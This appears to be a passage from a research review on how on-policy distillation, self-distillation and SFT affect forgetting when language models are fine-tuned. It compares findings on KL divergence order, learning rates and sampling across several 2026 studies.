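On-policy distillation separates the effect of sampling from the effect of reward. The student model generates a response, and a teacher model provides its probabilities for the next token at every step. Training moves the student's probabilities closer to the teacher's, without any reward for a correct answer.

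*On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar, 2026) used this setting to vary three factors independently: who writes the responses, the order of the KL divergence at each token, and the learning rate. The experiments trained Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models on scientific, medical and arithmetic reasoning. The order of the KL divergence had a clearer effect on task performance and the range of outputs than the source of the responses, which did not necessarily play a central role. The learning rate controlled how much the models forgot. KL(teacher‖student), the order that corresponds to SFT, worked well with responses from either model, while the opposite order worked better with the student's responses.

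These results make it more likely that unequal learning rates explain some of the forgetting in experiments such as Shi and colleagues'. Unequal rates explain less of the gap that Shenfeld and colleagues found, because their experiments tried a range of similar rates for both methods.

Piskorz and colleagues do not refute the explanation based on distance either. In distillation, the teacher determines the target whether the teacher or the student writes the responses, so a student that learns perfectly ends up with the same policy in both cases. RL with a verifier has many equally good targets, and sampling influences which one the model reaches. By using distillation, Piskorz and colleagues removed the choice between targets, and therefore the mechanism that Shenfeld and colleagues propose.

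Self-distillation keeps the target closer to the student by using the same model as the teacher, with extra information in its prompt. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) describes a version by Shenfeld and colleagues in which the teacher is given a demonstration and guides the student on the student's own responses. This reduced forgetting without an explicit reward, so a reward is not necessary for keeping old abilities, at least when the teacher is close to the student.

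*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) compares its on-policy method, SDPO, with SFT on successful responses from the same self-teacher. After training on programming problems, SDPO balanced learning and forgetting better than GRPO. The SFT model learned significantly less than the SDPO model and forgot more. As in Chen and colleagues' experiment, SFT caused forgetting even though its data came from a version of the model itself. However, the two methods differ in more than sampling, because SFT learns from finished text while SDPO learns from the teacher's predictions at each point in the student's own responses.

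Sampling from the model cannot help by itself, because the expected gradient of SFT on fresh, unfiltered responses is zero. Something, such as a verifier, a teacher or a demonstration in the prompt, has to favour some responses over others. *Learning without Overwriting* (2026) points out that the diversity of the pretrained model also matters, because self-distillation trains on the student's own responses. *Finetuning with Sampling* (2026) instead keeps the SFT loss and modifies outside data to be more on-policy. This could let SFT use solutions the model would not have found, while keeping the training text closer to what the model already writes.
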